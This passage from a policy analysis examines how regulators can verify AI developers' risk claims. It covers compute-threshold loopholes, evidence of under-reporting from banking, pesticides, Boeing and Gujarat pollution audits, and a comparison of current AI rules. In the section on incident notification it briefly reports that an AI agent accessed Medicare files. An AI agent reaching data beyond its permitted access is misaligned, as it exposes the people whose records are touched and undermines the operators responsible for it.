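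In AI policy, the most familiar first filter is a compute threshold, the number of training calculations above which a model is subject to extra duties. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and developers can estimate a run's compute before it starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU figure, and no known model exceeded the American one (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

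A threshold of this kind leads to different errors from the preliminary check, because a developer that stays under the threshold avoids scrutiny altogether, while one that fails the check is refused. The regulator loses 3 on a wasted review if the check wrongly passes a dangerous run, but loses 40 if the run stays under the threshold, because nobody reviews it.

Suppose 70 percent of runs are safe, the threshold exempts 60 percent of the safe runs and 5 percent of the dangerous ones, and checking whether a run is exempt costs nothing. The regulator approves the exempt runs automatically and reviews the rest in full. Per application, it saves 1.305 on reviews and loses 0.6 from the dangerous runs it exempts, so its payoff rises from 4 to about 4.7. (Random audits backed by large fines earned 6.58, but only with commitment.) If 15 percent of dangerous runs were exempt, the payoff would fall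 to about 3.6. The exemption is worthwhile only if fewer than 7.5 percent of the exempt runs are dangerous, the same break-even point as for audits.

Developers' incentives push that percentage up. A safe developer will get approval either way, so staying under the threshold saves it only some time and trouble. A dangerous developer that would fail the full review gains 100 by staying under. The developers with the most to gain from rearranging a project to fit under the threshold are therefore the ones the regulator most wants to review.

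### Getting under the threshold

Developers can get under a threshold by using training methods that need less computing power. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several of them and estimate the savings, though they warn that the estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure those savings.

In distillation, a developer uses an existing model to help train a new one, for example by having the new model learn from the older one's answers. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for savings in computation of up to about ten times. Suppose a developer trains a first model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and uses it to train a second with 4 × 10²⁴. If the saving is tenfold, the second model is as capable as one trained from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵, four times the EU threshold. Each figure is below the threshold but their sum is above it, so the outcome depends on whether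 the developer has to add them. Pistillo and Villalobos say neither the AI Act nor the executive order made that clear.

Another method is to enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which they estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the training compute. A model that would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch would need between 4.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵, so with savings at the upper end of that range it would fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

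The thresholds count only the computing power used in training, so a developer could also stay below them by using less in training and more when the model answers questions. Within limits, using 100 to 1,000 times more computing power per answer usually allows about 100 times less in training. The developer pays for the extra computing every time someone uses the model, so this method may appeal more to a company that plans a few very valuable uses than to one that serves millions of customers.

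Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks, raises a similar problem. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the United States count it once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training, because fine-tuning begins to measurably affect general performance at roughly that point. But this rule would also leave a loophole, since a developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 14 percent in fine-tuning, and go over 10²⁶ without having to count the addition.

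A developer can even get under a threshold without changing how it trains, by not counting some of the work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. According to the paper, that figure excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that had served as V3's teacher. A company might likewise count the 6 × 10²⁴ operations in its final training run, but not the 3 × 10²⁴ it spent on versions it abandoned or the 4 × 10²⁴ it spent on a teacher. Its reported total would be well under 10²⁵, although the project used 1.3 × 10²⁵.

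Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spent on the project, including abandoned versions and teacher models. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out abandoned versions. They also propose separate thresholds for money and computing power, either of which would trigger the rules. A developer can save computing power by paying people to write its training data, or save money by having machines generate it, but keeping both figures low is harder.

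Casper and colleagues would allow two exceptions, and developers could exploit either. First, developers wouldn't have to count models and data that others had made freely available, since those are open to everyone and their cost is often impossible to trace. A company could abuse this by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it, so they suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the previous six months. Second, work done only to reduce risks to society would be exempt, so that the rules don't discourage safety testing. Because a company could describe ordinary improvements as safety work, they would require an itemised report that justifies each exemption and that an auditor can check.

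Such a report means the threshold takes more work to apply, and some of its entries will depend on the developer's judgement about what belonged to the project. The regulator would also need to check some projects that claim to be just under the threshold, because otherwise the developer's unchecked figures would partly determine which projects fall below it.

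## What firms have reported when regulators relied on their own assessments

For years, bank regulators have let banks' own risk estimates determine how strictly the rules apply to them. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. Under Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own statistical models to estimate how risky each loan was, and a lower estimate meant it needed less capital. Banks had a duty to report, and they also needed the supervisor's approval for each model before using it for this purpose.

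### The same borrower, assessed twice

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used German central bank records to measure how accurate the estimates were. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new system, because running and certifying the models was expensive. These banks moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved the models, and some waited years. In the meantime, they estimated the risk of all these loans, but the estimates affected capital only for those already moved.

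A firm might therefore borrow from two banks, one that had moved its loan and one that was still waiting to. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical loan, correcting an error of that size would have raised the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

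Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual defaults. The errors were largest for the loans that banks rated safest. For the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks estimated an average default rate of 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent, almost nine times as high. For the quarter with the highest reported risk, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more. Most of that, €24.4 billion, would have been for the loans they rated safest.

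An error of 22 to 29 percent would do limited damage in the running example, where the regulator approves a run if the risk is at most 20 percent. Developers that understated their risk by this much could get approval for runs with a true risk of up to 26 or 28 percent. A regulator that knew about the bias could correct for it by lowering the limit to about 15 percent.

A ninefold error about a rare disaster is much more serious. Suppose a dangerous run did harm of 4,000 instead of 40. The regulator should then approve only runs with a risk below about 0.25 percent. A developer that reported 0.06 percent would pass easily, but if the true risk were 0.53 percent, each approval would leave the regulator worse off by about 11 on average.

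### How much the banks knew

Too low an estimate could be an honest mistake, so Behn and colleagues looked for signs that the banks knew their estimates were too low. The best sign is that loans under the new system had lower reported risk but higher interest rates, even for the same firm in the same year. The banks apparently charged for risk that they left out of their reports, and the supervisors didn't see the interest rates.

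The errors were also larger at banks that had more to gain from them. Banks short of capital reported lower risks than other banks did for the same borrower. At the banks with the most capital, the error disappeared and even reversed. Banks that depended heavily on lending also reported lower risks than banks with other sources of income.

Still, Behn and colleagues say their paper isn't about outright fraud. Banks didn't lower their estimates of default risk for existing borrowers when they moved those loans to the new system, and the understatement was mainly in new loans. By 2009, banks' estimates understated the default rate by 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it, and by 2010 the difference was about 1 point. The banks couldn't change an approved model without permission, but they could influence its inputs,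 for instance by ignoring doubts about a borrower's management.

This pattern could have arisen without any bank lying. Every bank's model is wrong about some borrowers, and the bank whose model is most optimistic about a particular firm needs the least capital to lend to it, so it may win the business. The loans it holds will then be the ones whose risk it has underestimated. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but it doesn't explain the interest rates, because a bank that honestly thought a borrower was unusually safe would have had no reason to charge it more. The interest-rate evidence is limited, though, because they had rates for only a small share of the loans and had to work them out from repayments and the borrowers' accounts.

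The supervisors had approved all these models and missed the pattern. They had hundreds of models to check and looked at them one at a time, so they had few defaults to judge each one by. Behn and colleagues could examine about 238,000 loans together. The researchers suggest that supervisors may have been overwhelmed or too close to the banks, but they can't tell which from their data.

Giving banks more freedom didn't improve the estimates. Some banks estimated only the probability of default, while others also estimated how much they would lose in a default. The second group reported less risk overall but had higher losses, although this difference was too uncertain to confirm once Behn and colleagues controlled for the bank and the borrower. The understatement was smaller for the very few borrowers with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because the supervisor could compare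 the bank's figure with the rating.

### Penalties that come later

Regulators used a different method for the risks banks take when trading in financial markets. A bank reports the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. The regulator later checks this forecast by counting how often the bank's losses exceeded it, and a bank with too many breaches has to hold more capital.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, collected these figures for 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. An honest and accurate bank should have about 0.63 breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged only 0.09 per quarter from 2002 to 2006, but 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which on its own makes the reports look sound and even slightly cautious.

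The crisis surprised everyone, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation (a measure of ordinary variation) lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter. A bank that simply took more risk should have reported a higher figure, and its losses would still have exceeded that figure on one day in 100. The extra breaches therefore mean that the reported figures were too low.

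The penalty rules offer another test of intent. A bank with up to four breaches in a year paid no penalty. At five, it faced closer supervision and a higher capital requirement, which kept rising up to ten breaches. A bank with four breaches had a strong reason to be careful, while a bank with five already faced much of the penalty. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. It's hard to see why the quality of a bank's model would change so much at that exact point. The sample is small, though, and only some of the 497 quarterly observations can be near the line.

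Banks with little capital also reported figures that responded less to recent swings in the market. Because each bank chose how much weight to give recent volatility, this suggests that these banks kept their figures low by giving it less weight.

The penalty failed to deter these banks partly because it came later. A bank short of capital during a crisis gains a lot from reporting low risk today, and may expect to be in better shape when the penalty arrives. Begley and colleagues find that the understatement was worse when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures. An AI developer running out of money would be in a similar position, and a penalty large enough to keep it honest in an ordinary year might then be too small.

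Stricter rules can also increase the temptation to understate risk. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) examined a change in US rules that was meant to capture trading risk better. But after the change, banks understated their risks by 50 percent more, and the risk they reported fell by 35 percent. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new rules were the cause.

### Studies missing from an application

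The banks' estimates were too low. Pesticide companies in the EU pay for most of the safety tests on their own products. The law requires them to include every study they have performed when they apply for approval or renewal, but they have left out whole studies.

In *What you don't know can still hurt you*, Mie and Rudén (2022) reported that a company had tested one form of the weedkiller glyphosate on rats in 2001 and found changes in their offspring's activity. A group of companies that included this one applied to renew glyphosate's approval without mentioning the study. The EU's chemicals agency later excluded the findings, partly because the application covered other forms of the chemical.

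Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, then searched for other cases. They identified 35 studies of effects on the developing brain that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Nine of these, or 26 percent, were missing from the EU applications, and they found no explanation for any of the omissions.

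Some of these studies affected EU decisions once regulators had them. Syngenta tested the insecticide abamectin in 2005 and 2007, but EU regulators got the results only after they asked for them between 2016 and 2018. The EU has since based its limits for safe exposure on those results, and these limits will restrict or end some uses, such as spraying apples. Two other missing studies also affected EU decisions, and Mie and Rudén think four more could. One made no difference, and they knew too little about the last to judge.

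They say they can't know why the companies left the studies out. In some cases, one company had paid for the study and another applied for renewal. For example, Bayer had paid for a study of the pesticide fenamiphos, and AMVAC later asked the EU to waive any requirement for such a study. AMVAC may not have known that one existed, and it would have had little reason to withhold it, since this was the study that made no difference. But in at least five of the nine cases, the company that had paid for the study was among the applicants.

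The figure of 26 percent doesn't show that companies held back their worst results either. Showing that would require comparing the findings of the nine missing studies with those of the 26 submitted. The method also can't detect studies that a company withheld from both regulators, so the true share could be higher. This type of study could also be a special case, because EU rules don't require it for every pesticide and an application without one can look complete. Regulators couldn't treat a missing study as a sign of bad results when they had no reason to think it existed.

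Even when a regulator has the study, it may interpret the results differently from the laboratory that ran it. In six of the nine cases, Mie and Rudén could compare the highest dose that the testing laboratory and the authorities each considered harmless to the young animals. The authorities chose a lower dose in four cases. In a fifth they chose the same dose but found a more serious effect just above it, and in the sixth the two sides agreed. A company can also choose a convenient test. The US regulator asked Bayer to test the fungicide fenamidone on a particular strain of rat because earlier studies had found changes in brain weight in that strain, but Bayer used a different one.

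EU law required companies to submit everything, but Mie and Rudén found that a company caught withholding an older study apparently risked only having to hand it over. They contrast this with the case of the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2012 pleaded guilty in the United States to withholding safety data on a diabetes drug and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million. In the audit example, a fine of zero would deter lying only if the regulator checked every claim before approval.

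Since March 2021, companies have had to notify the EU's food safety authority of each new study before or when it begins, a requirement similar to the registration of AI tests. Mie and Rudén expect it to stop companies from withholding new studies if the authority enforces it strictly. But it doesn't cover older studies, which most approved pesticides depend on. Of the 318 substances Mie and Rudén counted, only four had received their first approval in the previous five years.

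### What Boeing told the aviation regulator

The best evidence of deliberate deception comes from the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down. In 2018 and 2019, two of the planes crashed after a faulty sensor reading triggered the software and the pilots couldn't regain control.

Before airlines could fly the Boeing 737 MAX, a group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training pilots needed. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about the range of speeds at which MCAS, an automated flight-control system, could operate. The department states in its agreement with Boeing that the FAA therefore based its training decision on incomplete and inaccurate information.

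Boeing had a financial reason to want less training. A US House committee investigation, quoted in the trade publication AirInsight, found that Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training. It also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator, and had called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing kept this result to itself, and wasn't required to tell the FAA about it.

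A duty to disclose test results would have covered the simulator result, if Boeing had obeyed it, but it wouldn't have stopped the two pilots from giving the FAA group misleading information about something it was already examining. To catch that, the FAA would have had to check the pilots' statements against Boeing's records or test the software.

Boeing's admission is stronger evidence of intent than any statistical pattern, but it concerns only two employees. House investigators blamed the company more broadly, for what they called a "culture of concealment". Their investigation drew on five hearings and about 600,000 pages of documents, according to Fortune (2020), although the conclusions were those of the majority party's staff. The deception came to light because aircraft crashed. Nobody knows how many similar statements went unnoticed, so this case can't show how often manufacturers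 mislead regulators.

Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The fine equals the Southwest discount on about 244 aircraft. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Boeing improved its compliance with fraud laws over three years. The Department of Justice later found that Boeing had not done so, but in 2025 the department made a deal that let the company avoid prosecution, PBS reported. Other large firms might reasonably conclude that a government will hesitate to carry out threats against a company it depends on.

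### Auditors who started telling the truth

The best evidence that firms' reports can also become more honest comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. On paper, an auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports.

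The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the measurements, so some auditors had probably not taken them. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and the industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator didn't act on them.

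Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an auditing reform on 473 factories in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They applied the reform to half of the factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work. A technical agency repeated 20 percent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also linked the auditors' pay to how well their reports matched these checks.

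In the factories under the old system, 29 percent of the audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a much lower reading might have looked suspicious. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 80 percent.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is good evidence that incompetence or poor equipment didn't cause the false reports, because the same auditors could produce accurate readings when they had an incentive to.

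The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The old system had imposed the same duty to report for more than a decade and produced mostly paperwork, so the evidence supports such a duty when somebody checks the reports and acts on them.

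A similar improvement would make a large difference in the running example. Suppose private auditors pass every safe run, but also pass 80 percent of the dangerous ones because developers choose and pay them. A run that passes then has only a 0.74 probability of being safe, so the regulator refuses everyone and the audits are worthless. If a reform cut the false passes by 80 percent, to 16 percent of dangerous runs, that probability would rise to 0.94. The regulator would approve the runs that passed and earn 5.1 per application before the cost of the audits.

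The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. They have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped in the second year, but they didn't test this separately. A government that adopted only the cheapest part, such as random assignment, couldn't count on the same result. The researchers also caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

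### How far this applies to AI developers

No study seems to have measured how often AI developers understate their risks to regulators, and the method used to study banks would be hard to apply to them. Some of the banks' borrowers defaulted every year, so researchers could check thousands of estimates against actual defaults. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the disasters that a regulator asks about may never happen. If a developer reported a risk of 0.06 percent when the true risk was 0.53 percent, there would still be a more than 99 percent chance that no disaster occurred and the estimate appeared to be right.

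The banks had standard definitions, years of loan records and models that a supervisor had approved, and their estimates were still wrong in the banks' favour. AI developers have more freedom to decide what to measure and how, so their forecasts will probably be biased in the developers' favour too, though the bank figures can't show by how much. Public attention may help, because each new frontier model gets a great deal of it and a crude understatement is more likely to be exposed. A large bank, by contrast, can have more than 100 risk models that the public never hears about.

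Boeing, much like an AI developer, had a complicated product, engineers who knew far more about it than the regulator did, and waiting customers. But the flight speeds at which its software operated were a matter of fact, so prosecutors could show that the FAA had received a false account. An AI regulator that asks only whether a model is safe will seldom be able to prove that the answer was a lie. It would do better to ask which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, and what the results were.

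Public information about AI testing mostly shows how much room there is for choice. Examples include METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's private tests before it released Llama 4. Neither case involved a false answer to a regulator.

Agencies in different countries could compare the files an AI developer sent them, as Mie and Rudén did to expose problems with pesticides. This would reveal results that the developer gave to only some agencies, but not results it gave to none. To close that gap, Mie and Rudén suggest using the lists of studies that pesticide laboratories already keep for government inspectors. AI developers would need to keep similar lists of their tests.

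An AI regulator could also have someone repeat a random sample of a developer's tests, as in Gujarat. The technical agency there could measure the same pollutant at the same place a few weeks later. To repeat a test of an AI model, the checkers would need the developer to give them the exact version it tested and the tools, instructions and scoring rules it used.

AI companies also notify governments of incidents, which is separate from assessing risk in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI learned that its agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, had accessed Medicare files. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. The delay matters because the government can't begin to limit the damage until it knows. But the delay is weak evidence of whether the company's safety assessments are accurate, because a company has more reason to disclose an incident than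 a possible danger. The owner of the files might discover the incident from its own records, whereas a possible danger may never appear and nobody else is in a position to notice it.

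## Which of these models fits the AI rules in force and proposed

As of December 2026, developers did not need approval to train an AI model in the EU, China or the United States, including California and New York. Most of the rules call for the developer's own assessment around the time of release. The rules differ mainly in who can check that assessment and what a developer loses by lying.

| Regime | Who asks, and when | What the developer must show | Who checks | Cost of a false answer | Closest model |
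| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | European Commission, at the compute threshold and at release | How it assessed and reduced serious risks | The Commission, if it chooses to | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall | Tests the developer designs, with some audits |
| California's SB 53 | The state, at release and every quarter | Risk framework, transparency report, summaries | Nobody independent | Up to $1 million per violation | Cheap talk with a fine for lying |
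| New York's RAISE Act | The state, as in California, plus registration | Much the same | Nobody independent | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Security agencies, before release | The model itself, if the developer volunteers | National Security Agency | None | Voluntary disclosure, with tests the government sets |
| White House accord | No regulator; the companies made commitments | Internal controls | An auditor the company hires | None in law | Audits paid for by the audited firm |
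| China's filing rules | Cyberspace regulator, before public launch | A security self-assessment | The regulator | Correction or suspension of the service | Approval gate with a test the developer runs |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Federal government, before release | The model, its safety tests and release plans | National Security Agency | Release blocked if the review finds the danger | Full review with a deadline |
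| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | A new agency, before training and before release | Forecasts, then test results | The agency and a board of experts | Pause, delay or refusal | Scored forecasts and staged review |

### Europe's mixture of reports and audits

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive before training ends, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Developers can show they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories send the Commission a detailed report when they put a model on the market.

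Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. This is close to Bayesian persuasion, because a developer that chooses the standard can report every result truthfully and still pass a dangerous model. The developer also judges whether a model has changed enough to need an updated report.

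The Commission can demand more information and evaluate a model itself, so the scheme is partly an audit system. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and sent its first binding requests late that month. The Act doesn't say what share of models the Commission must examine, so developers have to guess the audit rate.

The fine for misleading answers may be too small to deter lying on its own. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion expects a new model to earn it €10 billion. The largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. To deter lying, the Commission would have to check 87 percent of reports before release. After release, even checking every model wouldn't be enough, because the developer would pay €1.5 billion and keep €10 billion. However, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it always discovered the lie, a recall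 that took away more than €8.5 billion of the earnings would make lying unprofitable. For a model that earns its money over several years, an early recall probably deters more than the fine.

### State laws without a gate

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. They also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Kwon and Casper note that the states receive these summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently verify them.

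Admitting that a model is dangerous doesn't stop its release in either state, so a developer gains less by lying than it would if it needed approval first. The penalties for lying are also small. Suppose an honest summary would cost a developer $10 million in extra scrutiny, and a developer caught lying would bear that cost plus a $1 million penalty. California would then have to check about 91 percent of summaries to make lying unprofitable.

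California may learn more from employees than New York does. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns. New York has no equivalent protection, but it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

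New York also comes closest to imposing a duty that applies before training starts. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The filing registers the company, but developers don't need the state's approval for a particular training run.

### China's filing before launch

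China's system is closer to pre-approval. Under rules from 2023, a company must assess its own security and file with the cyberspace regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Although this step is called a filing, officials can test the model and ask for changes before they list the service, so in practice the company has to wait for the listing.

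A technical standard from 2024 requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions and the model to answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. The company writes the questions, but the regulator sets the pass mark and can ask its own. Many of the risks in the standard concern what a service might tell its users, such as banned political content, so a good result is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The requirement also doesn't apply to training or to models that a company keeps for its own use.

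### Voluntary review in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review and expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or permits. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

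The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, based on classified tests of their abilities in cyberattacks. The government designs these tests, so a developer can't choose an easy one, but it can decline to take part. In the disclosure model, the regulator would treat that silence as bad news, and the developer would lose its approval. Under this scheme, a developer that declines faces no such loss because it can release the model anyway.

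Outsiders have little information about the White House framework for testing AI models. The White House finished it in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. It recommends assessments by federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money.

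The government also has a civilian testing centre in the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a separate accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor that a company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest that auditors in Gujarat had before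 the reform.

The accord is voluntary but could have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might eventually use them to judge whether a company was careless.

### A compulsory review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would require review before release. Developers would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, which could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without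 them if the government missed its deadline.

In the running example, a full review of every application earns the regulator 4, and approving everyone loses 5. If the regulator misses the deadline for a share *u* of applications, its payoff is

4(1 − *u*) − 5*u* = 4 − 9*u*.

The review does more harm than good once the regulator misses about 44 percent of its deadlines. A developer with a dangerous model would also have a reason to answer questions slowly. If late applications counted as refused rather than approved, the payoff would be 4(1 − *u*), which never falls below zero, but safe developers would be refused whenever the agency was late.

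Drug regulation also began with a short deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962.

### A training permit, step by step

*Certified Safe* contains the fullest proposal for approval before training. It calls for a new agency in the US Department of Energy and takes most of its procedure from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

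The developer first discusses its plans informally with the agency and estimates how much compute it will use. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the developer submits its plans and checkpoint forecasts and applies for a Training Authorization. A board of agency officials and independent experts decides how closely to examine the project. It can inspect the company and request any information it needs to verify the application. If the board is satisfied, training can begin.

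During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint while the agency inspects the developer's safety and security measures. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts. The board can then demand stronger precautions or pause the run, for example if the new figures would probably have led it to reject the application.

Meanwhile, the two sides prepare for the release decision. The agency leads in writing the requirements the model must meet, and the developer leads in planning the tests that will show whether it meets them. After training, the developer runs the tests and the agency checks the results. Approval comes with conditions on how the developer may use the model.

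A developer could mislead the agency at every step:

| Step | What the developer could do | Model that applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute estimate | Understate it and avoid the process altogether | Preliminary screening |
| Application | Forecast too little ability, or give a very wide range | Cheap talk and scored forecasts |
| Checkpoints | Test with little effort, or leave out a bad result | Withheld evidence |
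| Test plan | Choose tests the model is likely to pass | Bayesian persuasion |
| Release tests | Falsify data, or repeat a test until the model passes | Audits |
| After approval | Release a different model, or drop the safeguards | Audits |

*Certified Safe* anticipates some of these problems. For example, the agency could take on projects slightly below the compute threshold, and spending on such a large run is hard to hide. But the proposal accepts wide forecast ranges for unusual models, which lets developers be vague. Grossman's apple buyers assumed that a vague label meant the fewest apples it allowed, and the agency should likewise assume the most dangerous result in a range. If a developer forecasts that its model will solve between 40 and 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the agency should require the precautions it would want at 70.

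A low forecast might also let a developer start a run that an honest forecast would have blocked. The developer then risks losing whatever it has spent by the time a checkpoint reveals the truth, which works like a fine. If it has spent 25 on the running example's scale, the checkpoint has to expose the lie at least 80 percent of the time to deter the developer from lying. A later checkpoint puts more of the developer's money at risk, but it also gives a dangerous model more time to develop.

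The board must also be willing to stop the run. Its members may find that hard after the company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if they approved the original forecast.

### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell warn that simply copying drug regulation would probably work badly for frontier AI. Approval works for drugs partly because the agency knows it is approving a particular molecule. A company can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or adapt it for different purposes, and it is hard to say how much has to change before the company needs a new approval.

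Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI than for drugs. One firm usually prepares the whole application for a drug, while several organisations may train, modify and operate an AI model. A developer could answer truthfully about its own work and say nothing about what its customers will do with the model. Some AI risks may spread from one system or user to another, so a trial on a small group might not contain the harm or show how large it could become.

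Drug regulators also have help spotting products that avoid the approval process. Insurers normally pay only for recognised treatments, doctors work under professional rules, and police enforce drug laws. AI has few comparable checks, particularly on models that a company uses only internally.

Frontier AI does meet one of the conditions. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be more feasible in an industry with few firms, and only a few companies train the largest models. They also expect better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to reduce some of the difficulties. They therefore argue mainly against adopting the drug model unchanged.

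### The dispute over pre-approval

Supporters of approval say voluntary rules leave too much to the developer. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the House bill, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. *Certified Safe* adds that few models would need approval, that firms would have to share safety information to get it, and that requiring a permit before training would make firms protect a model before anyone could steal it.

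Opponents worry about delay and cost. Trump's order calls overly burdensome regulation a threat to American innovation, and *Certified Safe* acknowledges that compliance could be too expensive for small firms and that applications might overwhelm the agency. Carpenter and Ezell note that libertarian critics would rather rely on self-regulation and lawsuits, but reply that medicine already uses both alongside approval, so choosing one doesn't rule out the others. They add that most of the cost of approval comes from the tests, not from the agency's decision. For AI, the burden would therefore depend heavily on what the agency asked developers to prove.

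The timing of approval involves a trade-off that both sides could accept. Suppose a review lowers the regulator's payoff by 3, whether it takes place before training or before release. A review before training is right 90 percent of the time, like the honest forecasts in the earlier example, so the regulator's payoff is 5.1 − 3 = 2.1 per application. A review before release is always right, but a share *g* of the harm from a dangerous run has already happened through theft or internal use, so the payoff is 4 − 12*g*.

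Approval before training is better if *g* is above about 16 percent. If the early review is right only 80 percent of the time, its payoff falls to 0.2, and *g* has to be above about 32 percent. The early review also stops some safe runs, 7 in every 100 applications at 90 percent accuracy and 14 at 80 percent, which is the drawback opponents have in mind.

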